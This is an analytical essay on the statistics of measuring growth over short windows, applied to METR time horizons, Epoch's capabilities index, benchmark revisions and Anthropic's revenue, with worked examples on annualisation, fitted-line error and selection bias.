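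Year-on-year growth can mislead too, because an unusual starting point distorts it as much as an unusual end point does. Output of Singapore's restaurants and other food services fell by 43.0% in the second quarter of 2020, when the government banned dining in, and rose by 48.1% a year later. Output was still about 16% below its 2019 level.

One-off events distort annualised rates more than year-on-year rates. The Bank of Canada's *Measuring Economic Growth* gives the example of a labour dispute, whose effect on a quarter compounds when economists annualise. Suppose an economy grows steadily by 0.5% a quarter, and a strike lowers output by 0.5% for one quarter. The annualised rate drops from 2.0% to zero, then jumps to 4.1% when the strikers return. Year-on-year growth only dips from 2.0% to 1.5%.

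The OECD's *Quarterly National Accounts* (2024) does not annualise quarterly growth, and notes that its US figures therefore differ from the official ones. The United States publishes only annualised rates, according to Ho and Fong, while Canada and Japan publish both kinds.

One good reason to annualise is stronger for AI than for GDP. Statistical agencies can always compare one quarter with another, but AI companies release models at irregular intervals. Growth of 41% in two months and growth of 183% in six months are the same rate, an eightfold increase per year, but hardly anyone would notice without converting them to a common unit.

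Two figures in the same unit can still differ in precision. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists the revenue growth of leading AI companies as 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and "8x annualised to date" in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only a few months of data, although it looks like the next point in a yearly series.

Annualised quarterly rates also show a turn in the economy sooner than year-on-year growth, which covers the whole past year. Singapore's economy was already recovering in the third quarter of 2020 while its year-on-year rate was still negative. Plain quarterly growth would show the turn just as early, but it can't be compared directly with yearly rates. The Bank of Canada cites average quarterly growth over half a year as a compromise between timeliness and volatility.

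### From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6

METR's estimate doubled from about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 56 days later. A year contains 6.52 intervals of that length, so the annualised growth factor is 2^6.52, or about 92. Rounding the interval up to two months, which adds about five days, reduces the factor by almost a third, to 2^6, or 64.

The error of the estimate matters much more. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reports. To see what annualising does to it, we can treat the error as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. The logarithms of 5 and 66 are 2.58 apart, so the interval extends 1.29 to each side of its midpoint, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.66. We can also centre this error on the 12-hour estimate and pretend that the figure for GPT-5.2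 is exact. The calculation is then:

change in ln(horizon) = 0.69 ± 1.29

log growth rate = 6.52 × (0.69 ± 1.29) = 4.5 ± 8.4

The 95% range of the log growth rate therefore runs from −3.9 to 12.9, or about 0.02 to 400,000 times a year. At the top of the range the horizon doubles every 20 days, and at the bottom it halves every 65 days. A trend of 8 times a year, or a doubling every four months, is only 0.6 standard errors below the estimate of 92 times a year, so the step is no evidence that such a trend had steepened.

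The exact limits depend on the assumptions. METR's interval is not centred on 12 hours, even on a log scale, and annualising its two ends directly gives 0.3 to about 6 million times a year. The upper limits are not realistic. METR said in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* that it did not think the high upper limit of the similarly wide interval for Opus 4.5 reflected the model's actual capabilities.

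The error in GPT-5.2's estimate would widen the range, while any error that the two estimates share would narrow it. If both have a standard error of 0.66 and a correlation of ρ, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.66 · √(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.5, the two effects balance and the range stays the same. At 0.8 it shrinks to between 0.45 and 19,000 times a year, and at 0.9 to between 2 and 3,900. Even that last range includes the growth rates implied by every doubling time that forecasters seriously discuss, from two to seven months. METR has not published the correlation.

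Smaller changes to the measurement can shift the annualised rate just as much. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he recalled as 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. If the estimate for GPT-5.2 stays at 6 hours, the annual growth factor is 6.5 with an 8-hour result and about 2,600 with a 20-hour result. The unpublished tasks alone suggested an increase of 10 to 35% instead of a doubling, which annualises to a factor of between 1.9 and 7.

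### What became of Anthropic's 81-fold growth

An annualised rate can fail even when the measurements are good, as with revenue, which a company can count far more precisely than METR can measure a horizon. Todd reported that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled in the quarter (3⁴ = 81). VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling a developer conference that the company had planned for growth of 10 times a year and had seen 80 times.

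Annualised growth figures are easy to misread. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, omits the qualifier "on an annualized basis", which the text correctly includes. Eighty-fold growth in one quarter would have taken Anthropic's revenue from about $9 billion a year to $720 billion a year by the end of March. Comparing 80 with the planned 10 also exaggerates the plan's error, because it suggests that revenue was eight times the planned level. Growth of 10 times a year is a factor of 1.78 a quarter, and revenue grew by a factor of 3, so by the end of March it was about 1.7 times the planned level.

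Anthropic announces its revenue as a run rate, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Like annualising a growth rate, this projects a short period over a year, but it multiplies a level instead of raising growth to a power, so a 5% error in the month's revenue remains a 5% error in the run rate.

Willison collected Anthropic's statements up to May. The July figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the last two come from company disclosures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The right-hand column shows what the run rate would have been if it had kept growing by a factor of 81 a year from the end of 2025.

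| Date | Run rate | At 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | $9 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | Over $30 billion | $29 billion |
| During May | Passed $47 billion | $39 to $56 billion |
| End of July | $65 billion | $117 billion |
| 30 September | $71 billion | $243 billion |
| 31 October | $81 billion | $350 billion |

The projection held into May. By the end of July it was nearly twice the actual run rate, and by the end of October more than four times. Over the whole ten months the run rate grew ninefold, which annualises to 14 times a year. Amodei's plan for 10 times a year was too low but much closer than 81. Todd had judged the faster rate unlikely to last because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers, and he put Anthropic's longer-run growth at about 10 times a year.

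Later short windows gave very different rates. From the end of July to the end of September, the run rate grew by 9%, which annualises to 1.7 times a year. In October alone it grew by 14%, or 4.9 times a year when annualised. If Anthropic calculates run rate by multiplying each month's revenue by 12, part of that difference may arise because October is a day longer than September. Revenue per day would then have grown by about 10%, which annualises to 3.3 times a year instead of 4.9.

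Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing contains a more reliable record, the revenue the company booked. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025, so revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year, so auditors may not yet have checked the quarterly figures for 2026.

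The quarterly growth rates below come from Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. The comparisons with 2025 use the earlier revenue figures in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and the second-quarter growth of 1,368% that *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Annualised factor | Multiple of the same quarter of 2025 |
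|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | 132% | 29 | 13 |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36 | 15 |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6 | 12 |

Even for the first quarter, booked revenue gives annualised growth of 29 times instead of 81. A quarterly total covers three months, so it smooths out a surge that appears in full when only the last months of two quarters are compared.

The last two columns differ sharply for the third quarter. Revenue was still about 12 times its level of a year before, the figure in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), because the comparison included the surge of the first half. The annualised factor showed the slowdown immediately, falling from 36 to 4.6. Economists value annualised rates for this timeliness, and the drop here was far too large to come from rounding or calendar effects.

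But 4.6 is no more reliable as a forecast than 81 was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%, and the annualised factor would have been 5.3 instead of 4.6. If prices then stayed at the new level, the cuts and discounts would not reduce growth again the next quarter, but the annualised figure includes their effect four times.

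## How long must the window be?

The comparison of GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 uses only two models. An analyst can use every model in the window by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons. The slope of the line is the log growth rate. The usual method, least squares, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. An error in one model's horizon changes this slope less than it changes a two-model estimate, but the slope's precision still depends heavily on how much time the window covers.

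### The error of a fitted line

Let t_i be the release date of model i in years, t̄ the average date, and y_i the logarithm of the model's horizon. Suppose the models lie on a true line with slope g, except for independent random errors with a standard error of s. These errors, the scatter, include mistakes in measurement and anything else that puts a single model above or below the trend. The least-squares slope is:

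ĝ = Σ (t_i − t̄) · y_i / S, where S = Σ (t_i − t̄)²

The error in y_i therefore enters the slope multiplied by (t_i − t̄) / S. The variance of the slope is s² times the sum of the squares of these multipliers, which simplifies to s² / S. The slope's standard error is s / √S.

S grows as the release dates spread out. If n models come out at even intervals from the first day to the last day of a window of T years, S equals T² · n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1)), and the standard error is:

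SE(ĝ) = (s / T) · √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1))) ≈ s · √12 / (T · √n)

With two models, the exact formula gives √2 · s / T, the same as for two points. The approximation on the right works when n is large.

A longer window usually contains more models. With r releases a year, n is r · T, and the error is roughly s · √12 / (√r · T^1.5). Halving the window therefore multiplies the error by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The models are closer together in time, which doubles the error, and there are half as many of them, which multiplies it by another 1.4. For very short windows, the exact formula gives a slightly smaller factor, about 2.5.

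The table applies the exact formula to a true trend of eightfold growth a year, with eight releases a year and a scatter of 0.4. That scatter puts a typical model a factor of 1.5 above or below the trend. The confidence intervals METR published in January 2026 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 imply measurement errors of nearly this size, 0.36 and 0.37.

| Window | Releases | Standard error of the log growth rate | Range containing 95% of measured yearly factors | Same range as a doubling time |
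|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 1.07 | 1 to 66 | 2 months to no growth at all |
| 1 year | 8 | 0.43 | 3.4 to 19 | 2.8 to 6.7 months |
| 2 years | 16 | 0.16 | 5.8 to 11 | 3.5 to 4.7 months |
| 4 years | 32 | 0.06 | 7.1 to 9.0 | 3.8 to 4.2 months |

Fitting a line to all eight models in the one-year window reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. Suppose the last model has a true horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes but METR estimates 12 hours, an error the size of METR's own correction for Opus 4.6. The fitted growth rises from 8 times a year to 10.4. In a comparison of two models released two months apart, the same error would multiply the estimated yearly growth factor by 15.

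The table also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the scatter as known. An analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same few points, and four points can lie close to a line by luck. Statisticians allow for this by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from Student's t-distribution. For a line fitted to four points, the multiplier is 4.3. If those points showed growth of 8 times a year and a scatter of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.08 to 810 times a year. With eight points over a year, the multiplier would be 2.4 and the interval would run from 2.8 to 23.

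Eight releases a year is also a generous assumption. METR's January series has 11 frontier models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about four a year.

The necessary length depends on which rates the analyst wants to tell apart. Suppose the true doubling time is four months, and the analyst wants an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude some other value. The two log growth rates must then differ by at least 2.8 standard errors. Under the table's assumptions, the window must be about 15 months long to exclude a doubling time of seven months, and just over two years long to exclude one of five months.

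### Shocks that persist

These calculations assume that each model's deviation from the line is independent of the next model's. That is reasonable for luck in a test run, but much less so for a better training method, because later models also use the method and their scores stay higher too.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) compares the two assumptions for technologies that improve exponentially, as in Moore's law. With y for the logarithm of the quantity, g for its growth per period and e for the random shock, they are:

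Trend-stationary: y_t = y_0 + g · t + e_t

Random walk with drift: y_t = y_(t−1) + g + e_t

In a trend-stationary series, a shock affects one observation, and the next one returns to the trend line. In a random walk, each observation starts from the previous one, so shocks accumulate, and forecast errors grow the further ahead one forecasts, even if the forecaster knows g perfectly. Earlier research had typically fitted the trend-stationary version, but *How predictable is technological progress?* argues for the random walk.

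The best estimate of growth in a random walk with normally distributed shocks is the total change divided by the length of the window. The steps between consecutive models add up to the last value minus the first, so everything in between cancels. If the shocks of one year have a standard deviation of σ, those of T years have a variance of σ²T. Dividing the change by T divides this variance by T², which leaves σ² / T:

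SE(g) = σ / √T

The error from persistent shocks doesn't depend on the number of releases, so testing more models in the same window doesn't reduce it. Halving the error takes a window four times as long. A least-squares line does up to 10% worse here than using only the two end points, because it gives weight to values in the middle that add no information about g.

A real capability series probably contains both kinds of error. The next table again assumes a true trend of eightfold growth a year and a line fitted to eight releases a year. The persistent shocks have a standard deviation of 0.4 over a year, a value chosen only for illustration.

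| Window | 95% range with persistent shocks only | 95% range with persistent shocks and one-off errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 to 25 | 0.7 to 87 |
| 1 year | 3.5 to 18 | 2.5 to 26 |
| 2 years | 4.4 to 14 | 4.1 to 16 |
| 4 years | 5.2 to 12 | 5.2 to 12 |

One-off errors cause most of the error in a six-month window, so more releases or better tests would help. By two years, most of the error comes from persistent shocks, so doubling the number of releases would reduce the standard error only from 0.34 to 0.33. Even a four-year window leaves a range of 5.2 to 12, compared with 7.1 to 9.0 if there were only one-off errors.

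In principle, an analyst can tell which kind of error is present from the correlation between consecutive steps. After a one-off error the series falls back, so an unusually large step tends to come before a small one, and the correlation is −0.5. In a random walk it is zero. But METR's 11 frontier models provide only ten steps, so the standard error of the correlation is about 0.3, and −0.5 is hard to distinguish from zero. The analyst should therefore not assume whichever kind of error is more convenient.

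### What a longer window costs

By both formulas, the longest possible window is best, but only if the growth rate was constant throughout. Suppose that horizons doubled every seven months until a year ago and have doubled every four months since. A line fitted to the last two years averages the two log growth rates and gives growth of 5.1 times a year, while the current rate is 8. With a scatter of 0.4 and no persistent shocks, 95% of such measurements would fall between 3.7 and 7.0 times a year, so the longer window would usually give a precise estimate that is too low for the present.

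In this example, a one-year window is right on average but has a standard error of 0.43. The two-year window has a bias of 0.45 and a standard error of 0.16, for a typical total error of 0.47, so the two windows are about equally bad. The larger the change in the growth rate, the better the shorter window does relative to the longer one, but the analyst doesn't know in advance whether the rate changed, or when. Some forecasting methods combine short and long windows for this reason.

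### METR's doubling times by start date

METR's January 2026 update shows how much the choice of window matters by giving the doubling time from three start dates, for both the enlarged task suite and the original one.

| Models released since | Doubling time, enlarged suite | 95% confidence interval | Growth over one year | Doubling time, original suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | None given | 3.6 times | 195.8 days (162 to 223) |
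| 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times (4.8 to 11) | 165.3 days (129 to 211) |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | None given | 17 times | 108.9 days (no interval given) |

If the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is correct, the horizon reaches one working month in February 2028 at the first rate, in June 2027 at the second and in January 2027 at the third.

Only the middle estimate for the enlarged suite has an interval, and that interval leaves out an important source of error. METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but not models, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the companies had released somewhat better or worse models, or for shocks that later models inherit.

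The new tasks changed the shorter-window rates considerably. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the 2023 window, fell by 35% and 57%. Those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, near its end, rose by 55% and 11%. Points near the ends of a window affect the slope of a fitted line most, so both changes made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old horizons in the new fit.

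Further releases have so far changed the longer-window figures little. *Old/New*, Poleg's collection of charts, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's data up to April 2026.

Errors in the human timings appear to matter less to the doubling time than the start date does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because such errors affect old and new models alike. Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 55%.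 ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger programmers to the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional and so could distort the slope.

### Choosing the start date after seeing the data

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if an analyst applied the same window to many repetitions of history. But people who look at the chart first often start the window where the line seems to bend upwards. The bend may be real, or one or two models may have scored low there by chance. Starting from a score that is low by chance makes the fitted slope too steep. The standard error doesn't account for this, because in another repetition the analyst would have started the window somewhere else.

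Reporting the steepest of several fits can greatly overstate a trend. If a trend is steady at 8 times a year, and an analyst fits the six-month, one-year and two-year windows from the first table, all ending on the same day, the steepest fit will overstate the log growth rate by about 0.5 on average, which turns 8 times a year into 13. Most of this error comes from the six-month window, because the noisiest estimate is the most likely to be extreme. The usual confidence interval for the chosen window doesn't account for the two discarded ones, so it is centred too high and is too narrow.

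METR reduces this problem by publishing all three rates. Quoting only the 89-day figure brings it back, even if METR had good reasons to look at 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggested in March 2025 that growth might have accelerated in 2024, and the revised version of their study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), repeats the suggestion beside its main estimate of seven months. They had already seen the 2024 models when they first suggested this, so those models cannot serve as an independent check on it.

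Later models can help test whether the doubling rate has changed. The leading model in the original study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged suite. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later and reached 320 minutes, which implies a doubling every 113 days. That is much faster than the long-run figure of 196.5 days and somewhat slower than the figure of 88.6 days. But if the errors in the two horizon estimates are independent, the 95% range for the doubling time runs from about 70 to 260 days and includes both figures. Formal tests for a changed rate can distinguish between them better by also using the models released in between.

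### A price trend that reversed with the window

Analysts can avoid choosing a window based on its results by setting a rule for it before anyone sees the estimates. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used such a rule to study AI model prices. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, but buyers care more about the price of a completed task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Newer reasoning models use many more tokens, so the price per task could rise while the price per token falls.

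Zhu compared prices at equal capability by regressing price on a capability score estimated from benchmarks. Each regression covered a moving window of several months and gave the price change for the final month. Zhu then chained these monthly changes into an index. A longer window makes each regression steadier, but the first monthly change requires a full window of data. The data on tokens per task went back only to early 2025, so seven-month windows gave 11 monthly changes and 13-month windows gave five.

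In the first version of the paper, the two window lengths led to opposite conclusions. With seven-month windows, the price per task rose 63% a year (a log rate of 0.49), while the price per token fell. With 13-month windows, the price per task fell 60% a year (a log rate of −0.92), faster than the price per token did. The 60% figure was annualised from a change over only five months.

The rule selected the largest window for which the two indices shared at least 12 monthly values. This was the seven-month window, and Zhu did not treat the 13-month result as evidence. The rule prevented Zhu from choosing a window because its answer looked more interesting, but it could not make the data more informative. The estimated gap between the two price trends was 0.98 log units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.95. The November 2026 revision withdraws the finding. In that version, the per-task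 result still changes sign, from +0.79 a year with seven-month windows to −0.48 with 13-month ones, and every interval includes zero.

In the revision, a rule fixed in advance also gave a doubtful answer. The main index, of prices per token, originally ran from January 2025 to August 2026. Zhu read nearly all the August prices from live web pages and the earlier ones from archived copies, and the two kinds of page listed models differently. Only nine listings had a price in both July and August. The index fell by about a third from July to August, even though the median price change was zero among the 203 models that Zhu could match by other means.

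Zhu overruled a rule, set before this inspection, that would have kept August. Ending the window in July instead lowered the estimated decline from 0.73 to 0.51 log units a year. Starting one month later, in February 2025, lowers it to 0.43. Fitting a line through all the months instead of comparing the two ends gives 0.58. Its interval, 0.20 to 0.96, is about as wide as the earlier one, 0.11 to 0.89. The months in the middle add little precision because the index is a chain of monthly changes, so an error in one month carries over to all later ones, as in a random walk.

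Dropping August looks justified because the fall probably reflects the switch between kinds of page. But Zhu made the decision after seeing how far August moved the result, and the interval around 0.51 does not account for the uncertainty of that decision. Zhu disclosed the change and reports the rate for both end dates, so readers can see that one month out of nineteen accounts for about a third of the original decline.

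## How do benchmark scores differ from economic time series?

Statisticians developed many tools for measuring short-term growth, including seasonal adjustment and annualised rates, for series like quarterly GDP. A national statistics office adds up the output of a whole economy, publishes a figure every quarter and revises it when better data arrive. A frontier benchmark series keeps only the highest score, so it gets a new value only when a company releases a record-breaking model. Its scale also depends on a particular set of tasks. Each of these differences can make a growth estimate too high or too low.

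### Release dates instead of a calendar

GDP has a seasonal pattern, which statisticians estimate and remove. This seasonal adjustment works only if the pattern has been stable for several years, usually at least three, according to the United Nations' *Elaborating the accounts*, a draft chapter of the international manual on national accounts.

A frontier series, which tracks only record-setting models, has no regular seasonal pattern to remove. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that set records on its capabilities index (ECI). They came out between September 2024 and June 2026, with gaps of 16 to 104 days between records. Even if companies favoured certain months, the series would be too short for seasonal adjustment.

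Models are released at uneven intervals, which makes the gains from one model to the next hard to compare. OpenAI's o3 beat the previous record by 2.43 points 16 days after it was set, a rate of 55 points a year. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points after 61 days, a rate of 1.7 points a year. Epoch's line through all 13 models rises by 14 points a year.

The frontier is flat between records, so measured growth also depends on where a window starts and ends. Suppose capability grows eightfold a year and a new model sets the record every three months. A six-month window that starts just before one release and ends just after another contains three steps, which implies 23-fold annual growth. A slightly shorter window, starting just after a release and ending just before another, contains only one step and implies 2.8-fold annual growth. Measuring from one release date to another avoids this error.

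Changes in release timing can also look like faster progress, because companies finish models some time before releasing them. Suppose that delay shrinks from four months to two over a year. That year's releases then reflect 14 months of progress, so measured growth is 8^(14/12), or about 11 times a year instead of 8. When the delay stops shrinking, measured growth returns to 8, which looks like a slowdown even though research continued at the same pace.

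A pause between records is therefore weaker evidence of a slowdown than a quarter without GDP growth. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the ECI record of 162.5 points on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch's data had beaten it by mid-August. Epoch's trend line had risen to 164.5 by then, but its 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model extended down to 161.2, below the record, so two months without a new record were compatible with steady growth.

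### The record as a running maximum

GDP is a total, so errors in its parts partly cancel. If ten equally large industries each have an independent error of 5%, their total has an error of 1.6%. A frontier benchmark series records the highest score to date, and a model is more likely to have the highest score if its error was positive.

Suppose two models are equally capable, and each score has an independent, bell-curved error with a standard error of s. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, so the bias comes entirely from the gap. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 · s, and the average size of a bell-curved error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half the average gap is therefore:

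½ · √(2/π) · √2 · s = s / √π ≈ 0.56 s

A large positive error becomes more likely as the number of models grows. The table converts the bias into time horizons, using the scatter of 0.4 from the earlier examples and a trend of eightfold growth a year.

| Equally capable models tested | Average bias of the highest score | Typical overstatement of the time horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
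| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 25% | 1.3 months |
| 5 | 1.16 standard errors | 59% | 2.7 months |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 85% | 3.6 months |

Because scores are noisy, testing more models can raise the record even if the models aren't improving. If ten equally capable models came out one after another, the first would set the record. The second would have a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third a one-in-three chance of setting a new one, and so on. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, of the ten would count as frontier models. A chart of the frontier would show about three rising points and omit the low scores that would reveal the noise.

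A constant bias cancels out of the growth rate, as does any error that all scores share, so only a change in the bias matters. If each record is the best score among two equally capable models at the start of a year and among ten at the end, the bias rises by 0.97 standard errors, and growth of 8 times a year appears as 11.8 times. Growth also looks faster if newer models have noisier scores. With five models at both dates, an increase in the standard error s from 0.2 to 0.4 over the year makes growth of 8 times appear as 10.1 times.

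The real bias is usually smaller. Models that take the same tasks share part of their error, and the shared part doesn't affect which of them comes first. If the errors have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten models and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.09 standard errors instead of 1.54. The bias also shrinks when one model is clearly better than the rest.

On the ECI, the leading models are often close together. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, both within Fable 5's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Either could be the more capable model. But the number of close contenders does not seem to have grown. Seven models in Epoch's list came within three points of the record without beating it between January and mid-August 2025, and six did so in the same months of 2026. An increase in contenders therefore probably explains little of the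 index's recent rise.

Evaluators can remove the bias by retesting each record-holder on new tasks and using only the second score. That score is still noisy, but it is right on average because nobody used it to pick the model.

### Scores that stop at 100%

GDP has no upper limit, but a percentage score cannot exceed 100. A 4-point gain eliminates 8% of a model's failures if the model starts at 50%, and 80% of them if it starts at 95%.

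Analysts often convert scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks a model passes. Log-odds are zero at 50% and grow without limit as the score approaches 100%. METR's success curve and the ECI both use this scale.

| Starting score | Score after a gain of 4 points | That gain in log-odds | Score after a gain of 1 in log-odds | That gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.16 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
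| 95% | 99% | 1.65 | 98.1% | 3.1 |

The choice of scale can create or hide a change in the growth rate. If a model family's log-odds rise by 2 every year from a start of −3, its score goes from 5% to 27%, 73%, 95% and 99%. The yearly gains are 22, 46, 22 and 4 percentage points. Progress speeds up and then nearly stops when the score is plotted as a percentage, although it is steady in log-odds.

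A benchmark loses information near its ceiling, and converting scores to log-odds doesn't restore it. The standard error of the log-odds is 1 / √(n · p(1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks and p is the score. For 100 tasks, it is 0.2 at a score of 50%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. The few remaining failures therefore have a large effect on the estimated growth rate, and some of them may come from flawed tasks.

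### When equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's method assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight-line relation with a flexible curve, f, which may flatten but never falls:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, t is the human time, and β is a slope that all models share. The time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If f is a straight line, each doubling of the horizon requires the same increase in α. Where f is flatter, the same increase produces more doublings. If the slope of f were a fifth of its usual value, an increase in α that normally produces one doubling would produce five.

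Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a span of 3.9 doublings, and close to a straight line elsewhere. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes lies on the flat part. Nguyen and Fithian compared the models' chances of success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. At every length, the chances differed much less between a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon than they did for other jumps on the chart.

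They checked the curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizon estimates moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The two fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction hardly affects recent horizons. But it changes their ratio to some of the earlier ones, and therefore the estimated growth between them.

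METR's published horizons may still be a good guide to ability. Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled estimates of α matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), better than their own corrected horizons did. A likely reason is that METR's straight-line fit uses each model's results on tasks of every length, which limits the influence of the flat stretch. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore seem to represent nearly equal gains in ability. But for a model on the flat stretch, the published horizon in minutes may not be the length of task it completes half the time.

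This agreement may not last. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the current suite should follow the same straight line. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult than day-long ones, for example, the horizon could double several times quickly even if models aren't improving unusually fast. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while ability keeps growing.

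### Revisions and vintages

Statistical offices publish early GDP estimates from partial data and revise them when fuller data arrive. Economists call each published version of a series a vintage. Under the United Nations manual, offices should also align their quarterly figures with the more accurate annual ones, a procedure called benchmarking that is unrelated to AI benchmarks. AI capability has no fuller annual survey that could later correct a quick estimate. Evaluators instead revise their estimates when they find mistakes, repair tasks or introduce new task suites.

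METR's first published horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from six to nearly 98 hours, according to AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its method, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) traces the error to regularisation, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to keep it from following noise. METR's program chose h and β for each model by maximising:

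10 × (fit to the results) − β²

The penalty favoured small values of β, which made every success curve slightly too flat. METR found that this generally raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

An analyst who mixes estimates published at different times mistakes such a correction for growth or decline. With the current estimates, the increase from 6 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 equals 92-fold growth per year. Combining the current estimate for GPT-5.2 with the first published estimate for Opus 4.6 raises this to about 315-fold.

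METR had kept the results of each run, so it could refit every model at once. The United Nations manual similarly recommends recalculating GDP history from the original data where possible, because this gives the most accurate series. When the tasks themselves change, evaluators have to rerun the old models, which they can do only while they still have access to them.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, needed such a rerun. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a second version in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. When Epoch tested a selection of notable models on the new version, scores rose and rankings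 stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Scores from the original and corrected versions of a benchmark aren't interchangeable, even if both versions rank models similarly. Suppose a third of the original answers are wrong, spread evenly over easy and hard problems. A model that can solve 60% of the problems scores 40% before the correction and 60% after it. Comparing one model's old score with the next model's new score would add 20 points of false progress.

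ARC Prize also revised the launch results of its puzzle-game benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. In the March 2026 version of its paper, the best score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview; in the April version, it was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The revision raised the best score by only 0.13 percentage points, but it lowers any growth factor later calculated from that score by 26%.

When economists cannot recalculate the old part of a series, they often splice it to the new one. They take a period for which both versions exist, divide the new value by the old value, and multiply all earlier values by that ratio. This assumes the change had the same proportional effect in every period.

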